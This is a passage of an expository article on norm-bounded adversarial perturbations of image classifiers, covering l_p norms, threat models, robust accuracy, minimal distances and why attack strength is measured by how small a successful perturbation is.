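# Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations: attack strength and perturbation size

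## Classifiers, perturbations and the ways of measuring their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning classifier that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In the standard example, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but after someone shifts the pixel values by amounts a viewer would not notice, the network labels the new picture an ostrich. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, which an attacker exploits by adding words to an email or keywords to a file.

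Researchers study such perturbations partly because real attackers have reasons to look for them, and partly because the perturbations show how badly a model can behave in the worst case, which tests on random inputs rarely reveal. To define "small", they usually treat the change as a vector, measure it with a norm (a mathematical notion of length) and allow only changes whose length stays under a fixed bound.

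Work from 2013 set up the problem in roughly this form, from two directions. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) approached it from computer security. The attacker alters a malicious file so that it passes as legitimate, but must stay within a maximum distance of the original. The distance represented the attacker's effort, or how much the changes harmed the attacker's purpose, since a spammer who rewrites too many words loses the message. In the main experiment, the inputs were PDF files represented as counts of about 100 keywords, and the bound was the number of keywords the attacker could add. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier.

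Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make an image recognition network assign it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". One of their networks, a small one for reading handwritten digits, fell to 0% accuracy on its training images under perturbations that averaged 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale where black to white is 1). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, produced an error rate of 0%. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends heavily on its direction, which an attacker can choose, as well as its size.

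### The classifier and the perturbation

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of C class labels. For a colour image, the numbers are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images 32 pixels on a side, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

The last layer of a neural network computes one score per class, and these scores, z_1 to z_C, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

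Let y be the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

margin(x) = z_y − max z_i, over all classes i other than y

The model is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The size of the margin means little by itself. As Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes the margin a thousand times larger without changing any decision, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. A large margin on an unperturbed photograph is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Robustness depends on whether some permitted change to the input can push the margin below zero.

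That change is the perturbation δ, a vector with one entry per coordinate, and the model receives x + δ in place of x. Whatever the size of δ, x + δ must be a valid input. For images, this means that every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1 (the box constraint), so a pure white pixel can only get darker. Other kinds of data have different rules. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues let keyword counts go up but never down, because objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file.

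Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, which happens when the margin is negative. A targeted attack names a wrong class t, such as the ostrich in the earlier example, and succeeds only if the model ranks t first. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted perturbations over all C − 1 wrong classes. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

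### Four measures of size

Write δ_i for the change to coordinate i. Four measures of δ are in common use:

- l_0 is the number of coordinates with δ_i ≠ 0.
- l_1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ_1| + … + |δ_d|.
- l_2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²).
- l_∞ is the largest single change, max |δ_i|.

The last three are l_p norms, defined by the formula (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p); l_∞ is the limit as p grows. The l_0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector should double its length, but doubling every change doesn't alter the number of changed coordinates. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of coordinates. They count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, so an l_0 size of 10 in their sense can mean up to 30 changed coordinates.

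All perturbations of size at most ε form a region around the input. Mathematicians call this region a ball, whatever its shape. With three coordinates, the l_2 ball is an ordinary sphere with its interior. The l_∞ ball is a cube, and at its corners every coordinate has changed by the full ε. The l_1 ball is an octahedron whose corners lie on the axes, where one coordinate has changed by ε and the others have not changed. An l_0 bound limits how many coordinates change but not by how much, so with a bound of 1 the region consists of the three axes, extending as far as the box constraint allows.

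The shape of the ball matters because the most damaging perturbations tend to lie at its extremes. Suppose the score depends linearly on the input, with weight w_i on coordinate i, so that the perturbation changes the score by Σ w_i δ_i. Under an l_∞ bound, the attacker's best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Under an l_2 bound, it is to change each coordinate in proportion to its weight. Under an l_1 bound, it is to put the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight. Under an l_0 bound of k, it is to pick the k coordinates with the most effect and push each all the way to 0 or 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as increasingly dense from l_0 through l_1 and l_2 to l_∞.

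Under an l_∞ bound, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if the weights have average magnitude m over n coordinates, the score moves by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the l_∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score shifts by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no coordinate moves by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the main reason that adversarial examples exist, because it requires only that a model behave roughly linearly and have many inputs.

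Under the box constraint, a coordinate can change by no more than its distance to 0 or 1, so an attacker with the usual l_1 bound of ε = 12 cannot put the whole perturbation into one coordinate. When the score is linear, the best step starts with the coordinate that most affects the score per unit of change, moves it as far as the box allows, and continues with the next until the total change reaches ε. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated in *Mind the Box* that this step changes more than 2ε coordinates on average when the pixel values are random. For ε = 12, that is more than 24 of 3,072 coordinates, which is still very sparse. The box also cuts into the l_2 and l_∞ balls, but much less, because their bounds are far smaller.

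### Why a small change should leave the label alone

All of this assumes that y is still the correct label for x + δ. If the perturbation turned an image of a 3 into an image of a 7, a classifier that labeled it "7" would be right.

For Szegedy and colleagues, the assumption was close to common sense, since a change too slight to see does not alter what an object is. They connected it with the smoothness assumption behind many learning methods, that points very near a training example share its class, and found that deep networks violate this smoothness assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a sharper argument specifically for l_∞. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of δ is below that precision, a camera or file format would have discarded the difference, so a sensible classifier should not react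 to it. Real networks come close to failing this test. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

However, the precision argument applies to fewer cases than people usually assume. A bound of 8/255 is eight grey levels, well above anything that storage discards, so the case for bounds of that size rests on human judgement about what the picture still shows. That judgement depends on the data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, Goodfellow and colleagues used a bound of 0.25, about eight times as large, and noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses bounds from the earlier literature.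 Researchers chose those bounds so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball, though whether they chose well is disputed.

Biggio and colleagues needed a different justification for their bound, because adding fifty keywords to a PDF leaves its harmful code in place and the file just as malicious. The bound limits the attacker's effort, so it would make sense even if every change were easy to see.

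### The threat model and robust accuracy

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of any defence, arguing that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the picture altogether. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

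In the norm-bounded setting, the attacker wants a wrong label and may add any δ whose l_p size is at most ε, provided that x + δ stays inside the box. The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the whole model, including its parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how each score responds to a slight change in each coordinate. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

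One reason to assume white-box access is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that the security of a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Another is that a model that withstands every permitted perturbation also withstands those a less informed attacker would find, while a model that withstands only the latter may fail on others. Keeping the model secret may also give it little protection. In one scenario tested by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker's only access to the trained classifier was the labels it returned for 100 sample files. The attacker trained a substitute on those files and attacked the substitute, and the resulting PDFs evaded the real classifier almost as often as those of an attacker with complete knowledge.

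With a threat model fixed, robustness becomes a number. Robust accuracy at a bound ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. In symbols, for N test inputs x_1 to x_N:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of x_i with margin(x_i + δ) > 0 for all δ such that ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x_i + δ lies in [0, 1]^d

An input counts as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong for even one δ in the ball. At ε = 0 the input cannot change, so the formula gives ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because each ball contains all the smaller ones.

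Nobody can check every δ in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks, which search for a δ that makes the model err, and count the inputs on which the search fails. The search can miss a δ that would cause an error, so the estimate may be too high but is never too low.

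The top model in Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, from 2021, classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly. Under an l_∞ bound of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 66.58% against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses as its standard test. The model's developers had added a further attack and got 66.56%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 66.56%, and neither evaluation shows how much lower it might be.

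### The usual bounds, and why their numbers do not compare

Research on images has settled on a few bounds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses six as reference points, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. No l_0 bound is as well established. The right-hand columns below express each bound in more tangible terms. Their ImageNet figures assume images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 coordinates.

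| Data set | Measure | Usual bound | If every coordinate changes equally, each moves by | Coordinates that could go all the way from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_1 | 12 | 1.0/255 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | l_∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | none |
| ImageNet | l_1 | 40 | 0.07/255 | 40 |
| ImageNet | l_2 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 9 |
| ImageNet | l_∞ | 4/255 | 4/255 | none |

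Suppose a perturbation changes all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by exactly the l_∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.0314. Its l_1 size is 3,072 × 0.0314, or about 96, and its l_2 size is √3,072 × 0.0314, or about 1.74. The perturbation therefore exactly meets the l_∞ bound, but its l_2 size is three and a half times the l_2 bound and its l_1 size is eight times the l_1 bound.

An l_2 bound of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of 0.5/55.4 per coordinate, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. This is less than a third of the 8/255 that the l_∞ bound allows, even though 0.5 is about sixteen times 8/255. But the l_2 attacker can also put the whole change into one coordinate and move it by half its range, which the l_∞ bound forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so neither threat model is strictly more permissive, and robust accuracy under one does not determine robust accuracy under the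 other.

The conversion also depends on the number of coordinates. An l_∞ bound allows the same change per pixel at any resolution. A fixed l_2 or l_1 bound allows a smaller average change per pixel as the image grows, which is part of why the ImageNet bounds in those two norms are larger than the CIFAR-10 ones, while the ImageNet l_∞ bound is smaller. Even at 40, the ImageNet l_1 bound allows less than a tenth of a grey level per coordinate when the change is spread evenly, so it is useful only to an attacker who concentrates the change on a few coordinates.

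Papers also report perturbation sizes in different units. Some put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where the bound of 8/255 becomes 8. Szegedy and colleagues divide the l_2 size by the square root of the number of pixels, so their reported distortion of 0.058 on 28 × 28-pixel digits corresponds to an ordinary l_2 size of about 1.6.

Because norms measure size differently, Carlini and colleagues conclude that an adversarial example with an l_∞ size under 0.1 is useful to know about but does not refute a defence's claim of robustness up to an l_2 size of 1.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation can have an l_2 size as high as 5.5.

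## Why success with a smaller perturbation makes an attack stronger

Perturbation sizes in different norms do not compare, but within one norm they do. For a given model and norm, every input has a minimal distance, written d*(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it:

d*(x) = min ‖δ‖_p, over all δ such that margin(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ lies in [0, 1]^d

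d*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation of x that causes an error. If the model already misclassifies the unaltered input, d*(x) is 0. Otherwise, it is the distance from x to the nearest valid point on the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class ties with another for the highest score. A tie counts as an error here because an arbitrarily small further change can make the model choose the wrong class.

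Scionis and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε, so it follows directly from these distances. If five images have minimal l_∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the model's robust accuracy on them is 40% under the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 60% under a bound of 0.015. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers also measure robustness by the average or median minimal distance, which avoids choosing an ε.

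### Nested balls and the two senses of strength

The ball of radius ε around an input contains every smaller ball around that input. An error found within ε therefore also lies within any larger bound, and a model that makes no errors within ε makes none within a smaller bound either.

The bound ε is a maximum, so an attacker given a larger ε can reuse a smaller perturbation δ unchanged. Enlarging δ might even make the attack fail, since 2δ can move the input through the wrong class's region and out the other side. Because smaller perturbations remain allowed as ε grows, Carlini and colleagues check evaluations by looking at whether an attack's success rate ever falls with larger ε. If it does, the attack is probably flawed.

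A smaller ε makes a claim that an attack succeeds stronger and a claim of robustness weaker. Suppose someone makes a network misclassify a photograph with an l_∞ change of 2/255. That refutes any claim that the network is robust on this photograph at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. An error at 8/255 would refute only the claim at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues point out that an l_∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess, and we learn nothing about the model from an attack that succeeds at that size.

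Researchers nevertheless often call an attack stronger when its perturbations are larger. Carlini and colleagues write that "attacks that allow more distortion are strictly stronger", but in the same guide they recommend judging attacks with no size limit by how little distortion they need. Scionis and colleagues call attacks stronger when they succeed at smaller sizes, but also use "perturbation strength" to mean size.

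An attack method is stronger if it succeeds with a smaller perturbation, even though an adversary is stronger if it is allowed a larger one. An adversary, in a threat model, is a set of permissions. An adversary with a bound of 0.031 may use every perturbation allowed under a bound of 0.01, and more, so it can fool the model on at least as many images. An attack method is a procedure for finding perturbations. If one method finds an error at size 0.01 and another finds one only at 0.04, the first works for every adversary whose bound is at least 0.01, and the second works only for those whose bound is at least 0.04. In both comparisons, the stronger one succeeds in every case where the weaker one does and in some others, where the cases are images for adversaries and bounds for methods.

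Comparing two attacks by perturbation size is fair only if they are run on the same model and inputs, in the same norm and with the same goal. A targeted attack that needs a perturbation of 0.03 may be excellent even though an untargeted attack needs only 0.02. Access to the model and computation also matter. Carlini and colleagues mention the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels and often rivals the best white-box attacks in distance, but needs many more queries. One attack may also find smaller perturbations on some images and larger ones on others, in which case neither is stronger overall.

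Success rates at a single bound don't fully reflect this difference. At a bound of 8/255 (about 0.031), a method that finds an error with a perturbation of size 0.01 and one that needs 0.03 each score one success, even though the first has shown that a perturbation one third the size is enough to fool the model on that image.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Let d_a(x) be the size of the perturbation that attack a finds for input x. Because d*(x) is the smallest size at which any error occurs, d_a(x) can never be below it:

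d_a(x) ≥ d*(x)

Every successful attack thus gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. If an attack fails to find an adversarial example, its bound is infinite and therefore uninformative. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each input gives a valid upper bound that is at least as tight as that of any single attack.

Overestimating the minimal distance can lead to overestimating robust accuracy. In the example of five images, suppose an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.035 for the image whose minimal distance is 0.02. That is larger than ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), so the attack fails on the image at this ε, and the estimated robust accuracy is 60% instead of 40%.

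Lower bounds require a proof. If someone proves that no perturbation of size r or less causes an error, then d*(x) is greater than r. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) sets out the two approaches in these terms, with attacks working down towards the minimal distance and verification working up towards it. Together they give a bracket:

r < d*(x) ≤ d_a(x)

When the upper and lower bounds on the minimal distance meet, that distance is known exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to measure how much a good attack's distance exceeds the minimum. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on the MNIST digits and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn. For each of the 90 cases, they then used Reluplex, a verification program that either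 proves that no perturbation up to a given size produces the target label or returns one that does. They started with a range from 0 to the attack's distance and tested sizes within it, raising the lower end after a proof and lowering the upper end after a counterexample, until the range was narrower than 0.001.

In l_∞, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those cases, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible ones averaged 0.038. The average improvement per case was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found. The attack follows the gradient downhill and had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the known closest error, the same method found that error, but random starting steps helped little.

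Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a similar comparison using a pool of seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest successful perturbation from the pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%. The estimates also tracked the true distances very closely across inputs, so the pool would rarely make a fragile image look robust.

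These results are encouraging, but they come from networks small enough that researchers can compute the true minimal distance. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the attacks of its day "sometimes drastically overestimate" this distance. Researchers usually can't compute the true distance for large networks, so they don't know how much attacks still overestimate it.

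Marro and Lombardi also show that deciding whether a ReLU network errs within a given ball is NP-complete. ReLU networks, a common type built from sums, multiplications and a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, can compute any Boolean formula. A fast method for this problem would therefore also decide whether any Boolean formula can be satisfied. One run of the model shows whether x + δ fools it, but no comparably short check is known for the claim that no smaller perturbation would. The proof concerns the worst case, and the networks it constructs need not resemble trained ones.

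### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the minimal distance has a simple formula. Suppose there are two classes and the margin on an input x is w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ. To cause an error, the attacker must reduce the margin to zero.

The most damaging perturbation for each norm is the one given earlier for a linear score. At size 1, it lowers the margin by the l_1 norm of w under an l_∞ bound, by the l_2 norm of w under an l_2 bound, and by the l_∞ norm of w, the largest magnitude of any weight, under an l_1 bound. Under an l_p bound, this maximum reduction is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. No perturbation of the same size can lower the margin more, because Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q.

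The effect grows in proportion to the perturbation's size, so the size needed is the margin divided by the effect per unit:

d*(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

Unlike the margin, this distance does not depend on the scale of the scores, because rescaling w and b multiplies the margin and the dual norm by the same factor.

For a small example, take w = (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and an input with a margin of 0.65, ignoring for now the limits on valid inputs. The l_1 norm of w is 3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, its l_2 norm is √14.25, or about 3.775, and its l_∞ norm is 3. The minimal distances are:

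- in l_∞, 0.65 / 6.5 = 0.10
- in l_2, 0.65 / 3.775 = 0.172
- in l_1, 0.65 / 3 = 0.217

A different perturbation achieves each of these distances, and all three bring the margin exactly to zero. The table gives the size of each perturbation in every norm.

| Perturbation | δ | l_∞ size | l_2 size | l_1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step: every coordinate moves equally | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | **0.100** | 0.200 | 0.400 |
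| Step along −w | (−0.137, 0.046, −0.091, −0.023) | 0.137 | **0.172** | 0.296 |
| Change to the first coordinate only | (−0.217, 0, 0, 0) | 0.217 | 0.217 | **0.217** |

The sign-step attack is the strongest of the three in l_∞ and the weakest in l_1. It is the only one that succeeds with an l_∞ bound of 0.12, while only the step along −w succeeds with an l_2 bound of 0.18. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the norm.

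The limits on valid inputs can increase the minimal distance but never reduce it, because they only remove options. Suppose the first coordinate of the input is 0.05, so it can fall by only 0.05. That lowers the margin by 0.15 and leaves 0.50 for the other three coordinates, whose weights have magnitudes that sum to 3.5. If those coordinates have room to move, each has to change by 0.50 / 3.5, and the l_∞ distance rises from 0.10 to 0.143. The smallest l_1 perturbation now changes the first coordinate by 0.05 and the third by 0.25, so the l_1 distance rises from 0.217 to 0.30.

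With more than two classes, the formula gives a distance for each wrong class, using the difference between the correct class's weights and that class's weights. The minimal distance is the smallest of these. The nearest wrong class is not always the one with the second-highest score. If class A trails the correct class by 1.0 and the weight difference has a dual norm of 2, closing the gap requires a perturbation of size 0.5. If class B trails by 1.5 but its weight difference has a dual norm of 5, closing the gap requires a perturbation of only 0.3.

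### From the formula to neural networks

A neural network's margin is not linear, but near a given input it usually behaves much like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the margin, g. Replacing w with g gives a first-order estimate of the minimal distance:

d*(x) ≈ margin(x) / ‖g‖_q

The estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack for l_∞, is based on the same reasoning.

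The true distance can be smaller or larger than the estimate. It is smaller if the margin falls faster as the input moves away from x, and larger if the margin falls more slowly. The best direction may also change along the way, or a different wrong class may turn out to be closer. When the gradient is zero, the estimate is infinite, even if an error lies close by.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, break this failure into parts. They take as their unit the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts within the ball, ε‖g‖_q. In these units:

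- λ, the margin slack, is the original margin. A value below 1 means that the linear estimate puts an error within ε.
- κ, the one-step shortfall, is the part of the predicted drop that a single step fails to achieve.
- ρ, the drift, is the extra drop that an attack of many small steps achieves beyond the single step.

The margin left after the attack is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, and the model withstands the attack if this is positive. Suppose λ = 1.4, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7. The linear estimate puts the boundary at 1.4ε, outside the ball, and a single step leaves a margin of 0.5. The longer attack reduces the margin to −0.2, so the minimal distance is actually less than ε.

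Huang and colleagues measured these quantities on 42 pretrained image models under an l_2 bound of 0.25. Of the images that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly, 60.1% survived an attack of 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. The survival rate of DINO ViT-S/16 fell by just 2.0 percentage points. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which models would collapse (a rank correlation of −0.006), but the median drift after 10 steps predicted it well (0.811). A local linear picture is therefore much more reliable for some models than for others.

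The linear estimate is more accurate at very small perturbation sizes. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and found that the average size of the loss gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable each network was. The loss is the error measure that training minimises. Their perturbations were at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual bound.

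An attack can account for curvature by recomputing the linear estimate after every step, as DeepFool does. This can still miss the smallest perturbation, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why.

### Why random changes must be so much larger

The linear formula also explains why perturbations that ruin a classifier can be far smaller than the random noise it tolerates. Suppose all d weights have the same magnitude a. If an attacker moves every coordinate by s in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the margin falls by s·a·d. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the margin has mean zero and standard deviation s·a·√d. So s must be √d times larger for a typical random perturbation to change the margin as much as the worst-case one.

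√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and about 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. To illustrate the factor of 55, suppose the minimal l_∞ distance of a CIFAR-10 image is exactly 1/255, and ignore the box constraint. Random signs at that size cause an error only if all 3,072 are right, a chance of one in 2^3,072. At 10/255 the chance is still only about one in 70 million. At 55/255, more than a fifth of the pixel range, the standard deviation matches the margin and roughly one attempt in six succeeds.

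The factor changes if the weights are unequal. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that for noise drawn evenly from an l_p ball, the ratio of random to worst-case size is, up to a constant,

d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖_2

In l_2, this ratio is √d whatever the weights are. In l_∞, it is ‖w‖_1 / ‖w‖_2, which equals √d for equal weights but drops to 1 if only one coordinate has any weight, because there are then no effects from different coordinates to cancel each other. In l_1, the same one-coordinate classifier has a ratio of d, since random noise puts nearly all of its size on coordinates with zero weight. If the direction of w is random, the l_∞ ratio is about 0.8√d in high dimensions, so a factor close to √d is typical, though not universal.

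*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the l_2 result to curved boundaries and to attackers who are only partly free to choose the perturbation's direction. The attacker receives m random directions and can combine them freely. The smallest perturbation that succeeds is then about √(d/m) times the minimal distance. This factor is √d when m = 1 and the attacker is limited to one random line, and it falls to 1 when m = d and the attacker is unrestricted. An attacker with a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, so a classifier can withstand purely random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker who controls a small, random share of the directions.

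They tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images each and values of m from a quarter to a hundredth of d. The measured ratios were close to the predicted ones, averaging between 1.00 and 1.10 times their values. Both distances in each ratio came from an approximate attack, so each ratio compares two upper bounds.

The theory is weaker for purely random noise (m = 1), where the proven range is very wide. If the theorem's error parameter is 0.05, the constants for a linear classifier allow anything from about 0.3√d to 33√d. Some width is unavoidable, because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only at a very large distance.

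If the boundary between two classes is curved, the theorem also requires its curvature to be small, and the smaller m is, the smaller the curvature must be. When m is a thousandth of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be several thousand times the minimal distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, which looked flat except at junctions between classes. They estimated that the slice for one classifier met the condition at m = d/1,000, but the boundary could still bend in directions the slice does not show.

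*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that networks resist noise but fail under attack, and similarly infers that the boundary is close in a few directions and further away in most.

### Whether larger inputs are easier to attack

The worst-case distance need not be small just because the random distance is √d times as large. Fawzi and colleagues describe their result as a "blessing of dimensionality" because a classifier can withstand random noise on inputs very close to its boundary. Whether the worst-case distance shrinks as the input dimension grows depends on the margin as well as the weights.

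In the earlier example of a linear classifier with d weights of magnitude a, the l_1 norm of w grows in proportion to d. If every pixel contributes a similar amount of evidence for the correct class, the margin also grows in proportion to d, so the l_∞ distance to the decision boundary stays the same at any resolution. If the pixels' contributions largely cancel, the margin grows only like √d and the distance shrinks like 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the corresponding condition for l_2, which is that small adversarial perturbations are possible when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

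Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many small changes adding up in a roughly linear model. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes the objection that experiments have found linear classifiers that do not suffer from adversarial examples. The formula allows for such classifiers. Many inputs and a linear score can make the minimal distance small, but not if the margin grows as fast as the weights' dual norm.

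Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the rate at which the effect of a fixed change per pixel grows, from d to √d. Engineers normally start training a network with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√d, and the combined effect of the changes grows like d × 1/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues' rate of d assumes that the average weight stays the same size.

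They proved that the same growth holds for a broad class of deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent between layers, with a mean of zero and a variance set by the number of inputs to each neuron. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights. These conditions describe a network before training and do not cover residual networks, a widely used design in which some connections skip layers.

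For a given margin, the result implies that the l_∞ distance shrinks like 1/√d, the l_2 distance stays about the same, and the l_1 distance grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the l_2 and l_1 bounds grow with the image to keep the change per pixel constant, which is why they describe networks as increasingly vulnerable in every norm. With a fixed l_2 bound, vulnerability would not increase.

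*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that in a network with random weights, the distance to the boundary is very probably at least about 1/√d times the norm of the input, up to logarithmic factors. For images with typical pixel values, this lower bound gives the same three rates, so the distances should shrink no faster than the first-order analysis predicts. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mostly fitted the pattern, but the proof does not cover them.

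To find out what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels on a side by copying each pixel. They trained a separate network for each size, all with the same number of parameters. At the largest size d is 64 times greater, so in theory the gradient's l_1 norm should be eight times larger. The norm did grow in proportion to √d, and vulnerability increased with it. The copied pixels added no information, and a network that averaged them would have kept its original l_∞ distances. This supports the researchers' view that the vulnerability comes from the networks and not from the images.

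Training the networks on attacked images weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the effect was nearly gone. In a further test on real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, networks trained this way balanced accuracy and robustness better at full resolution than on shrunken copies. High resolution therefore does not by itself prevent robustness. All of these dimension tests used a very small bound, 0.08% of the pixel range (about 0.2/255), where a linear approximation is most accurate.

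Other researchers have argued that classifiers are vulnerable to small perturbations because of how the data are distributed. Their theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces by which almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space. If a class of images were spread fairly evenly over the cube of all possible images, nearly every image in the class would be close to a point that the classifier assigns to another class, however good the classifier was.

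Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that premise by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. They found that the share of the cube that a real class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so real classes do not spread out in the way most of the theorems assume. This leaves open the possibility of a robust classifier.

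Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier as image resolution rose, on every type of network they tried, including ones built to be robust. They measured perturbation size by the mean squared change per pixel, which is the l_2 size adjusted for the number of coordinates. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger perturbations than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. They did not determine the cause, which may be the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with real image data, or the architecture of the networks.

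## How attacks search for perturbations

The minimal distance d*(x) has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but for a neural network an attack has to search for it. The search aims for both a low margin and a small perturbation, and these goals conflict because a larger perturbation can push the margin further below zero. Cinà and colleagues therefore describe an attack as an optimisation problem with two objectives.

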